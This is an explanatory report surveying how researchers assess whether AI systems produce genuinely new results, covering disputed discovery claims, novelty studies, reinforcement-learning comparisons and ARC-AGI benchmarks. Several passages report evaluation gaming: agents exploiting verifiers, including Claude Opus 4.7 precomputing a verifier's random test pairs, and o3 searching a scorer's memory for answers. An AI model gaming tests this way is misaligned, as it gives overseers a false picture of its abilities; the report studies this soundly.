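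In September, OpenAI released a written paper and a Lean proof of its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen and his team at Cambridge found that the two do not match. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, Lean checked a different argument from the one people have been reading, and anyone judging the solution's originality must first decide which proof they mean. In October, OpenAI also claimed a result on Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundations of particle physics, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private, so outsiders can't yet check whether the result is correct or new.

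### Where the ideas came from

Even if a correct result had not been published before, the model may have got it from another source. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

How much this result shows about Claude's ability depends on whether the group's findings reached the system that Anthropic used. If they were in the text Claude was given, or in data that Anthropic later used for training, Claude may have had much of the answer already. Otherwise, Claude independently found what experts had needed years to work out. If the group had not yet published, the literature can't settle which happened. Someone would have to compare dated records of the group's conversations with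 Anthropic's logs and training data.

In a similar dispute in mathematics, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the Navier–Stokes problem, accused OpenAI of gaining access to their data and using their ideas, according to the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua (2026). OpenAI denies it. The report is second-hand, and neither side's account is proof.

Mossel argues that nobody can currently tell whether a language model reasoned its way to a result or retrieved it. He wants developers to publish the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model and the full conversation. He also describes how a false claim of novelty can arise without anyone lying. A user asks a model about its result, gets the reply that the result could not be found elsewhere, and takes this to mean that the result is new.

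His demand for transcripts is reasonable, and they would help greatly in the enzyme case. But he goes too far in treating the question as unanswerable without all four. Simple retrieval is a poor explanation when a model with no internet access proves, in several different ways, a famous conjecture that specialists have failed to settle for decades. The model may still have retrieved most of the ingredients of its proofs, and it is much harder to find out how many.

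Automated novelty checks might help with the volume of new results. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested such checks on 380 disguised research proposals, rewritten from 95 published machine-learning papers, and on 400 proposals containing ideas that researchers published later. The existing checks that rejected the most disguised copies also tended to reject the most ideas published later. The team's own method, which compares individual claims, caught 97% of the copies and wrongly rejected 1.5% of the ideas published later. However, each disguised proposal came with a pool of at most 20 papers that included the original. Finding the right paper among millions is much harder, as the Erdős announcement of 2025 showed.

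### What people supplied

King observes that people usually supply the problem, the representation of the data and the measure of success for a predictive model in science. The mathematical systems differ in how much of this people supplied.

| Result | Problem | Representation | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch, cap sets | Researchers chose it | Researchers wrote the skeleton and later restricted the search to symmetric sets | Researchers wrote a program that measures size |
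| Astra, FrontierMath Erdős | Bloom chose it | People wrote or reviewed the formal statement, and Astra chose the method of proof | Lean and a separate checking program |
| OpenAI's October manuscripts | OpenAI posed it | Mostly unknown, because few prompts are public | Lean for 42%, human readers for the rest |

FunSearch also got more guidance from its evaluator than Astra did. It needs a score that rises gradually, so that it can keep a slightly better program and build on it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because they saw no way to score proof attempts informatively enough. Astra had no such score. Lean could confirm individual steps and report errors, but it could not measure how much closer one incomplete strategy was to a proof than another. Astra had to supply more of the direction itself, which makes its five solutions stronger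 evidence of problem solving than FunSearch's larger cap set.

People still chose all the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the statements of crucial lemmas (the intermediate results on which a proof depends) is often much harder than proving them. A model that proves a conjecture has to find such statements along the way, so Astra must have some of this skill. But Erdős had already posed the questions, and mathematicians had spent decades establishing that they were worth answering.

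## Controlled measurements of how often agents produce something new

Epoch AI tested GPT-6 Astra on 68 open conjectures chosen in advance and reported the 66 failures as well as the two solutions. Several research groups have applied the same principle to programming, machine-learning research and competition mathematics. They classify every solution that models produce under fixed conditions, or a sample chosen by a stated rule. The share they call new ranges from zero to more than a fifth, largely because they define "new" differently.

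### Three novel approaches in 252 solutions

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, gave seven language models 36 tasks that required improving a working but deliberately poor program. The tasks included sorting numbers quickly, training a model to predict video and writing code for graphics processors. Agents had 2 to 12 hours, depending on the task, and an automated verifier scored their results against the starting program and an expert's solution. Each model attempted each task three times, and the researchers classified the best of the three, for a total of 252 solutions.

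Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the solutions into eight categories using the code changes, the agent's notes and a written rubric. The researchers then checked by hand every solution it had labeled novel, and kept the label only if the core idea clearly went beyond established approaches to the task.

In the largest category, with 111 solutions (44%), agents had stacked known techniques on top of each other. In a task about text search, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 first built an index of which documents contain each word, which is the textbook method. It then spent more than 20 rounds adding standard speed-ups. Another 16 solutions (6.3%) exploited the evaluation, and 3 (1.2%) were novel:

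- GLM-5.2 designed a circuit that compares two numbers without any spare bits for intermediate results. It split the inputs with gates that swap two bits depending on a third, restored them afterwards, and combined this with a standard way of writing logical functions.
- Kimi-K2.7-Code had to predict the next frame of a video. It estimated how the parts of the picture were moving, shifted them accordingly and corrected what was left over.
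- LongCat-2.0 had to ruin an image classifier by changing as few bits as possible. The usual method ranks bits by their estimated effect on the classifier's errors. LongCat-2.0 instead identified a few bits, in layers that rescale the network's signals, as a chokepoint for the whole network.

Li and colleagues point out that none of the three invented a new basic technique. Each used familiar components in a way that does not follow from the standard approaches to the task, which Boden would call combination. Video compression has used motion estimates and corrections for decades, so Kimi's approach was new only compared with the usual methods for its task.

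Exploits outnumbered novel approaches by more than five to one. In one task, the program had to count the edits needed to turn one string into another, for a million pairs of strings. Claude Opus 4.7 worked out how the verifier generated its random pairs, regenerated them before the timer started and looked up the answers. The rubric excludes such solutions from the novel category however clever they are. This is reasonable in a study of research ability, but the 1.2% figure therefore leaves out one of the main kinds of unanticipated strategy.

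The figure is also quite uncertain. If we treat the solutions as independent, 3 out of 252 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 3.4%. Some of the study's rules probably lowered the count. Under the rubric, the judge had to choose an ordinary category when in doubt, and the researchers reviewed only the solutions it had labeled novel, so any novel solutions it missed were not counted. Choosing the best of three attempts by score also discards new ideas that did not work well.

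None of the three novel solutions came from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which had the highest top scores. This could easily be chance. If all seven models were equally likely to produce a novel solution, all three would come from the other five models 36% of the time.

### No inventions in 540 submissions

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) measures part of what they call research taste, namely how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results when someone else has chosen the problem. The model describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries it out. The benchmark has eight unpublished tasks in machine-learning research, each with a budget of 40 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and budget.

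They sorted submissions into four classes:

- A *Tuned* submission follows an existing recipe, perhaps with different settings.
- A *Composed* submission combines published components in a way that does not appear in the literature, but uses each component essentially as published.
- A *Modified* submission changes the structure of at least one borrowed component.
- An *Invented* submission has at least one structural component that does not exist in the literature.

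Jaffe and Sherburn labelled 540 submissions that models had chosen as their final answers, 30 from each of 18 models, and classed none as Invented. They also labelled about 1,600 experiments from the most successful tenth of runs, including experiments that failed, and again found no inventions.

Although none of the 540 submissions was Invented, the true rate could be above zero, with a rough upper bound of about 0.6%. If a share p of submissions were Invented, the probability of finding none among n would be (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is 3/540 here.

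That bound assumes 540 independent, random draws, which these were not. Jaffe and Sherburn took equal numbers from the bottom, middle and top third of each model's runs, and they gave models from 2024 as much weight as the latest ones. For a single model such as Claude Opus 5.5, finding no inventions in 30 submissions only rules out rates above roughly 10%. All the submissions come from the same eight tasks. In the extreme case where either all models or none invent something on a given task, the sample amounts to eight observations, and up to 31% of similar tasks could still produce inventions. A realistic upper bound probably lies between 0.6% and these much weaker bounds.

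Models nevertheless did very well without inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Most submissions from the least efficient runs were Tuned, while most from runs at least half as efficient as the experts were Composed. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, at most one in 30 of any model's submissions was Modified.

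The experts' submissions were 20% Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. Since the experts invented nothing either, the agents' zero is not evidence of a weakness specific to machines. Forty hours on one processor may be too little to invent a new component, especially when a combination of published ones already works.

### Why other studies find more novelty

In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) report results that point partly the other way. They ran agents on ten Kaggle machine-learning competitions, each with between 877 and 3,747 published human solutions. For every agent solution, a program retrieved the most similar human ones, and GPT-5 rated how far the agent's approach differed from them on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-5's own solutions averaged 1.42, whereas human solutions that earned a gold medal averaged 0.74. But only 21% of GPT-5's runs performed well enough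 to earn any medal.

A solution that does not have to work can easily be different. As a check, Bhushan and colleagues took agents' solutions to one competition and scored how different they were as if they had been written for another competition with a different type of data. These averaged 2.39, well above everything else. The agents' solutions to the right problem scored much lower, so the researchers conclude that the agents were not simply diverging at random. That conclusion is reasonable, but the check also shows that a solution can score high just because it is irrelevant to the problem.

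The choice of human solutions also made GPT-5 look more original. The medal-winning notebooks date from after the competitions ended, when their authors could study the leaderboard and borrow from everyone else. Solutions that build on the best public work naturally score low on a measure of distance from it.

Bhushan and colleagues take their terms from Boden but use them more narrowly. They call a solution historically creative if it differs from what people published for that competition, and psychologically creative if it differs from the agent's earlier attempts in the same run. An approach that the model remembers from training can therefore count as psychologically creative. By this second measure, novelty fell steadily as runs went on. Changes in novelty from one attempt to the next were almost unrelated to changes in performance.

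The agents also had trouble turning a new approach into a good one. The researchers examined 92 attempts that were among the most historically novel and the least successful. In 87% of these cases the agent kept refining the same approach, and the median improvement was zero. One agent, working on cassava leaf diseases, found a highly unusual approach on its fourth attempt and then made little further progress with it.

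In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to solve 80 problems from American school mathematics competitions in multiple distinct ways. They compiled a reference set of 217 strategies from human solutions on the website Art of Problem Solving. Together, the models found 175 of these strategies and another 50 valid ones that were not in the set, so by this definition 22% of their 225 strategies were new.

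The researchers did not count superficial differences as novel. One problem asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. A neat solution arranges all nine cubes and ignores the last one, which gives 9!/(2! 3! 4!) = 1,260. Another adds the number of towers that leave out a red, a blue or a green cube, 280 + 420 + 560. GPT-5.4 started from all 3<sup>8</sup> = 6,561 possible colourings and subtracted those with too many cubes of any colour. The coders treated this as a version of the second solution, so they did not count it as novel.

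The reference set, however, was small, with fewer than three strategies per problem on average, and the researchers deliberately included problems with only one recorded solution. Yang and colleagues say that the 50 strategies are new relative to this collection and may well exist elsewhere in mathematics. Thirty-six of the 50 were in combinatorics and probability, where there are often many ways to organise a count.

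The models also found a narrower range of strategies than the website had. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 184 and Claude Opus 4.6 found 110, although this compares one answer per problem with a whole community's work. When the researchers ran 20 of the problems two more times, the combined total rose from 144 to 177 strategies, but only two of the 33 additional strategies were outside the reference set.

The definitions explain much of the difference between the studies:

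| Kind of work | What counts as new | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research (TasteVal) | A structural component that does not exist in the literature | 0 of 540 submissions |
| Program optimisation | A core idea outside the usual methods for the task that does not exploit the evaluation | 3 of 252 solutions |
| Competition mathematics | A valid strategy absent from the collected human solutions | 50 of 225 strategies |
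| Kaggle competitions | Distance from the most similar public solutions, from 0 to 4 | GPT-5 averaged 1.42 |

If a model solved a competition problem with a university textbook method that nobody had posted on the website, Yang and colleagues would count the strategy as new, but TasteVal would classify it as Tuned because it follows a published recipe.

The studies also count different things. The mathematics study counts a standard strategy once, however many models find it, while the optimisation study's totals of 252 and 540 include every use of a standard method. The models in the mathematics study were told to find several different strategies. The agents in the optimisation study were trying to get the highest score, so they had no reason to look for a new technique if a known one worked.

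### Automated and human alignment researchers

Researchers can also compare the ideas of people and machines by testing how well they work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents from Claude Opus 4.8 that devise training methods to correct faults such as deception or telling users what they want to hear in small language models. They also paid 28 researchers with AI safety experience to spend up to eight hours each proposing ideas. The 30 human ideas covered seven of the study's ten faults. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

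The agents could test and revise their methods, while each person submitted an idea without seeing any results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods. Even if all of them were equally good, random measurement error would typically put the highest score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

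The range of methods the agents explored is better evidence about novelty than their scores. Chen and colleagues listed common families of method for each fault from the existing literature, then assigned every proposal to a family. The variety of families stayed level or declined slightly as scores rose, and agents that explored more widely did not get better results. The agents seem to have improved mainly by working within known kinds of method, although a classification built from existing families is poorly suited to detecting a new one.

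In a further experiment, 30 runs that each began with one of the human ideas did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas therefore added little to what the agents could already find, perhaps because all the agents began by reviewing the literature. This doesn't mean that the agents' ideas were newer than the human ones, since a well-known method can perform better than an original one.

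### Strategies that the base model already had

The studies so far compare what models produce with what people have done. Another approach is to compare a model trained by reinforcement learning with its base model, the version before that training. If the trained model can solve problems that the base model could never solve, the training must have added that ability.

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a single problem, it follows the same formula as random sampling, 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, where p is the chance that each independent attempt succeeds.

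Consider an invented test with two problems. The base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. The average over the two problems is then as follows:

| Attempts allowed (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

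The trained model is nearly three times as likely to succeed on a single attempt. With 100 attempts, the base model will probably solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only one. Training has made a common strategy more common and eliminated a rare one. The same can happen in Avestimehr and colleagues' model when a system retrains on its own successes.

Scoring models on their best attempt can narrow the gap between them even with three attempts (k = 3). In Li and colleagues' study, the strongest and weakest models differed by 0.24 points on the average of three attempts but by 0.12 on the best of three. The weaker models could often reach good solutions but did so less reliably.

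Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared real models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and found much the same pattern as in the invented test. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the base models caught up and generally overtook them as k grew. The base models also gave fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had mainly made the models more efficient at finding solutions they could already find. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's written solutions could extend the range of problems it could solve.

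One objection is that a large k rewards guessing. In the AIME, an American competition often used to test models, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have about a 63% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' successful answers to hard problems and found sound reasoning behind most of them. Guessing is also a poor explanation for their programming results, because a program has to pass tests.

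In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) pursued the objection by counting an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. On AIME problems, the trained model then kept its lead even at large k. This supports the view that training had improved the model's reasoning, but the result depends on how accurately another language model judged that reasoning.

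Others replied that the training had been too short. For *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some puzzles that the base model had failed on every attempt, and the gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. This is hard to explain if training only helps a model find the same solutions more efficiently, though a model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning sometimes made new correct solutions practical to find, but generally lost more correct solutions than it added.

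The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can add a skill comes from an artificial task. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, made up functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so that a model could not have learned them in earlier training. The model first learned each function separately. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions then taught it to handle longer combinations it had not practised, whereas training on correct examples did not. The new skill was the ability to reliably combine functions the model already knew.

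These experiments used much smaller models than today's leading systems, so they cannot settle what current training adds. The dispute also depends partly on how many attempts are allowed, since that number determines what Avestimehr and colleagues call a generator's effective support. Training that raises the chance of finding a certain proof from one in a billion to one in ten makes the discovery possible in practice, even if the model could already have found it in principle.

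### How reliable the judges are

A judge's small errors matter more when novel solutions are rare. A judge that wrongly labelled 2% of 250 ordinary solutions as novel would report about five false discoveries, more than the total number of novel solutions that Li and colleagues accepted. Their manual review was a sensible protection against this. Missed inventions would weaken TasteVal's result. If its judge detects only half of all inventions, the upper bound rises from 0.6% to 1.1%.

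The wording of a rubric can also influence the result. Li and colleagues did not show their judge a worked example of a novel solution because they worried that the judge would look for similar ones. But their rubric lists, as a sign of novelty, turning a bit-flipping attack into a search for the weight whose removal makes the network collapse. This is very close to the idea LongCat-2.0 received credit for, so the rubric gave the judge a strong hint. The people who reviewed the solution agreed with the label, and they may well have been right.

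Jaffe and Sherburn let their judge, Claude Fable 5.0, search the web for up to 100 steps per submission. Searching makes the judge less likely to mistake an obscure published method for an invention. It could also make the judge too strict, because a long search will often find something similar, and the judge must then decide whether it is similar enough to matter.

Bhushan and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-5, more thoroughly. Three trained annotators rated 300 attempts, and GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with theirs. GPT-5 did not favour longer solutions, and a comparison with DeepSeek V3.2's ratings showed no sign that it favoured its own work. These checks covered only whether an attempt differed from earlier attempts in the same run. The researchers' more striking claim is that GPT-5's solutions are more novel than those of gold medallists. That claim depends on a comparison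 with thousands of human solutions, and the researchers did not validate those ratings against human judgement.

In the mathematics study, GPT-5.4 was one of the four models tested and also one of the two models that classified the strategies. The two classifiers gave the same label to 85% of 924 outputs, and people settled the disagreements. People also checked a sample of the outputs on which the classifiers had agreed, and chose a different label for about one in seven. The count of 50 could therefore be off by several in either direction.

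Apart from TasteVal, the studies offer little evidence of how much novelty to expect from a person under the same conditions. Li and colleagues classified only the models' solutions, so we don't know whether human engineers would have produced more than three novel approaches in 252. Engineers with a deadline of a few hours also tend to rely on techniques they know.

Researchers could check whether the standard for novelty is too strict by giving the judge some historical solutions that introduced important new methods, mixed with ordinary work from the same period. If the judge called most of those solutions ordinary, a count of zero for today's agents would be weak evidence that they produce nothing new. A language model would be an awkward judge for this test, though, because it has learned about those methods from later writing and might mistake them for standard practice.

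## Puzzle benchmarks and what they control for

Puzzle benchmarks do not need anyone to judge novelty, because the tasks should be new to every solver and a program marks the answers. The best-known example is the ARC-AGI series, which Chollet began in 2019 and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs.

### A grid puzzle and a game

In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours. Language models usually receive them as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour.

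*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from ConceptARC, a collection of easier puzzles in the same format. In each pair of grids, the first contains several objects and the second is a copy without the highest and lowest ones. One person described the rule as "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." To get credit, the solver must reproduce the rest of a new grid with every cell correct.

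ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win.

One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model played it in a test where it could also write and run code. The model wrote a program to navigate the maze. It then added a second for the rules of combat, a third to predict the patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. A person playing tu93 has to learn much the same things without a computer.

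### What the design holds fixed

Only 25 of the 135 games are public. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains in *ARC-AGI-3* that it uses 55 of the hidden games to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and keeps the other 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder and, by design, have little in common with the public ones.

The games also require very little knowledge. Players need to understand that objects persist and can collide, that shapes have insides and outsides, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. The designers excluded letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

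Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game entered the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which is true of people collectively but not of a typical person. OpenAI, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), estimates from the logs that the average tester scored 48%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, claims that humans reliably score above 90%. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but its estimate fits the entry rule much better than Alberto's.

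The score measures how efficiently a system plays. If people typically need h actions to complete a level and the system needs a, the system's score for that level is

(h/a)<sup>2</sup>,

up to a maximum of 115%. A system that takes 100 actions where people take 10 gets 1% under this formula. In practice ARC Prize stops it after about five times the human number, so a completed level is worth at least about 4% and an uncompleted one is worth nothing. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a system that completes the first three can get at most (1 + 2 + 3)/(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 40%.

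These conditions remove several weaknesses of case reports. The number of attempts is known and failures lower the score, which prevents selection effects within a test. Luck is also unlikely to help, because the designers aimed to reject any level that random play would complete more than once in 10,000 tries, though they were less strict about easy opening levels.

The scoring rule has changed. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original version, which compared systems with the second-best of ten people and gave no bonus for beating that person. By April, ARC Prize was instead comparing them with roughly the median of those who completed the level. Claude Opus 4.6's reported score rose from 0.25% to 0.50%, which moved it from third place to first. The easier baseline probably explains much of the increase.

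### From 0.5% to 63% in six months

ARC-AGI-1 remained largely unsolved for about five years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved around 20% of the hidden tasks by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that performance stayed below 20% until 2024. That year's best competition entry reached about 54%, and soon afterwards a pre-release version of o3 scored 88% on a different hidden set.

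People take about five minutes per task on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 30 seconds on ARC-AGI-1. Verified scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. The top score in its 2025 competition, where entrants had little computing power, was 24%, at a cost of 20 cents per task, according to ARC Prize.

The first models tested on ARC-AGI-3 could hardly play it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still reported scores below 0.5% in May 2026. The table shows results on hidden games, played without the special memory features that some companies offer.

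| Month in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the games when it was already above 90% on both older benchmarks, so success with grid puzzles did not guarantee success with games. In one set of tests, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, contrary to ARC Prize's expectation that machines able to finish the games would still need many more actions than people.

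### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

Astra achieved that efficiency with a different harness, under which its best score was 99.9%. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model pass written notes to itself from one turn to the next but does not preserve its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses two memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. One preserves the private reasoning, and the other, which OpenAI calls compaction, condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

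The dispute began in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI investigated its low score and found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest part of the game record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to interpret the game again on every turn, using less and less of the record. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

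ARC Prize had a good reason to distrust harnesses, which can contain their builders' insight into particular games. It had hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the other games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that a generally intelligent system should not need this kind of help.

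Chollet accepted that memory is a different kind of help. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, but allowing general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, but considered this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. The next table gives Astra's results at four levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

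| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the press compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses. Astra's comparable score is 62.7%. TNW also notes that Astra did much better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort, and concludes that the software mattered more than the reasoning.

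That conclusion is right about the size of the effect, but it overstates the software's contribution. A general memory feature contains no information about how to get past a guard in a maze. The model still had to work out the rules of each game, and the adapter let it retain its findings. The human testers could also remember their own reasoning, so in this respect the Provider Adapter gives a fairer comparison with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models. A drawback of the adapter is that ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning it preserves.

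Scores on the Standard harness seem to depend heavily on how well a model takes notes. This may be why Astra did better there with no reasoning than with a little. A model that does its thinking in its visible reply leaves itself more notes for the next turn.

### Games with a known way to win

Every ARC puzzle had a known solution before any AI system attempted it. In ARC-AGI-3 the system has to discover the goal as well as how to reach it, which makes these games harder than the ARC grid puzzles, but a person still set the goal, and several people had usually reached it within minutes. By contrast, the Erdős problems that Astra solved had no known solution, and nobody could say beforehand whether one was within reach.

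The possible moves are also limited. A player can press one of five keys, undo, or click on one of 4,096 cells, which gives at most 4,102 options on any turn. In METR's tests, o3 had a whole computer to work with and could search the scorer's memory for the answer. A model in the Standard harness can only submit a move, so it cannot use that kind of unanticipated strategy.

Plain search also works well in a closed space. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that maps the states it has visited and uses the map to explore systematically. Without any training, it completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels in six preview games, far more than the leading language models of the time. The winner of the preview competition also relied on informed search, using a small network to predict which actions would change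 the screen.

The limit on actions and the squared penalty now make such exploration much less rewarding, but they apply only to moves in the game. A model that has worked out the rules can simulate any number of moves before making one, and Astra wrote search programs to do this when it had the tools. Astra's low action counts are therefore good evidence that it learned the rules from few observations, which is close to what Chollet means by efficient skill acquisition, but weaker evidence about how it found its solutions once it knew the rules.

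If a system did find a surprising shortcut, its score would hardly reflect it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper considers a level that takes people 20 actions and a system that finds an exploit needing only two. Without a limit, the formula would give (20/2)<sup>2</sup>, or 10,000%, and this one level would dominate the score for the whole game. The rule caps it at 115% so that a "technical anomaly" cannot distort the result. The cap is sensible for a measure of average efficiency, but it gives a remarkable discovery about the same credit as slightly more efficient play, and someone would have to watch the replay to tell them apart.

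ARC Prize considers Astra's result real progress towards generalisation, but says that even a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", by which it means a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as people do. It describes the games as tightly bounded, with deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, and says they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. It is now considering how a future benchmark could test open-ended innovation.

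### When practice makes a new puzzle familiar

A model can't memorise the answers to hidden tasks, but it can still practise on similar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could work for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A developer asks a model to invent new grid puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of rounds, the model may have solved so many puzzles that a hidden one differs only slightly from one it has already seen. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this has happened with both benchmarks, intentionally or not.

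Part of its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gave the model grids of digits without mentioning the benchmark or saying which digit stood for which colour. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours used for those digits in the benchmark. This is strong evidence that it had seen ARC puzzles in training, but it doesn't show how much they helped.

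Beger and colleagues tried to measure the effect of familiarity by replacing each digit with an arbitrary symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0, leaving the puzzles otherwise unchanged. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2's score fell from 79% to 65% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and from 23% to 15% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. They conclude that the model had overfitted to the digits, though they call the experiment preliminary. Models may also process rows of digits more easily than rows of punctuation, which could explain some of the drop, and GPT-5.2 kept most of its score on ARC-AGI-1.

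Claude Opus 5 quadrupled the record on ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize attributed the improvement to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public, so the company could have trained it on similar games, though there is no proof that it did.

Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles made by Guanghan Ning, offers some independent evidence. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning says this pattern fits training on one genre of puzzle, but his benchmark cannot show what Anthropic's training data contained.

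A model that states the rules before its first move cannot have inferred them from playing, so it must have recognised the kind of puzzle. People who have played many computer games do this too. A game's details may therefore be new relative to a system's training data even though its general type is familiar, and a score does not distinguish recognising the type from working out the new details.

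### Right answers from unintended rules

Even if a puzzle is completely new, a correct answer doesn't show that the solver found the rule its author had in mind. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev et al., 2023) makes this point about a task involving counting and the idea of "greater than", which a system might solve by another strategy that happens to work.

Another ConceptARC puzzle shows a row of coloured cells, with each colour represented by a digit, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was instead to find the digits that occur least often, sort them and take the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. In invented examples, both rules give 5 for the row 2 5 8 and 7 for 4 4 7 1 1, but for 8 2 5 the middle digit is 2, while Claude's rule still gives 5. The digits are only labels for colours, so their numerical order should not matter.

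In the real puzzle, Claude's rule fitted every demonstration and also produced the right answer, so Claude got full credit. For the puzzle about the top and bottom objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, then by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule also fitted every demonstration but gave the wrong grid for the test. An unintended rule therefore earned credit only if it happened to produce the same test grid as the intended one.

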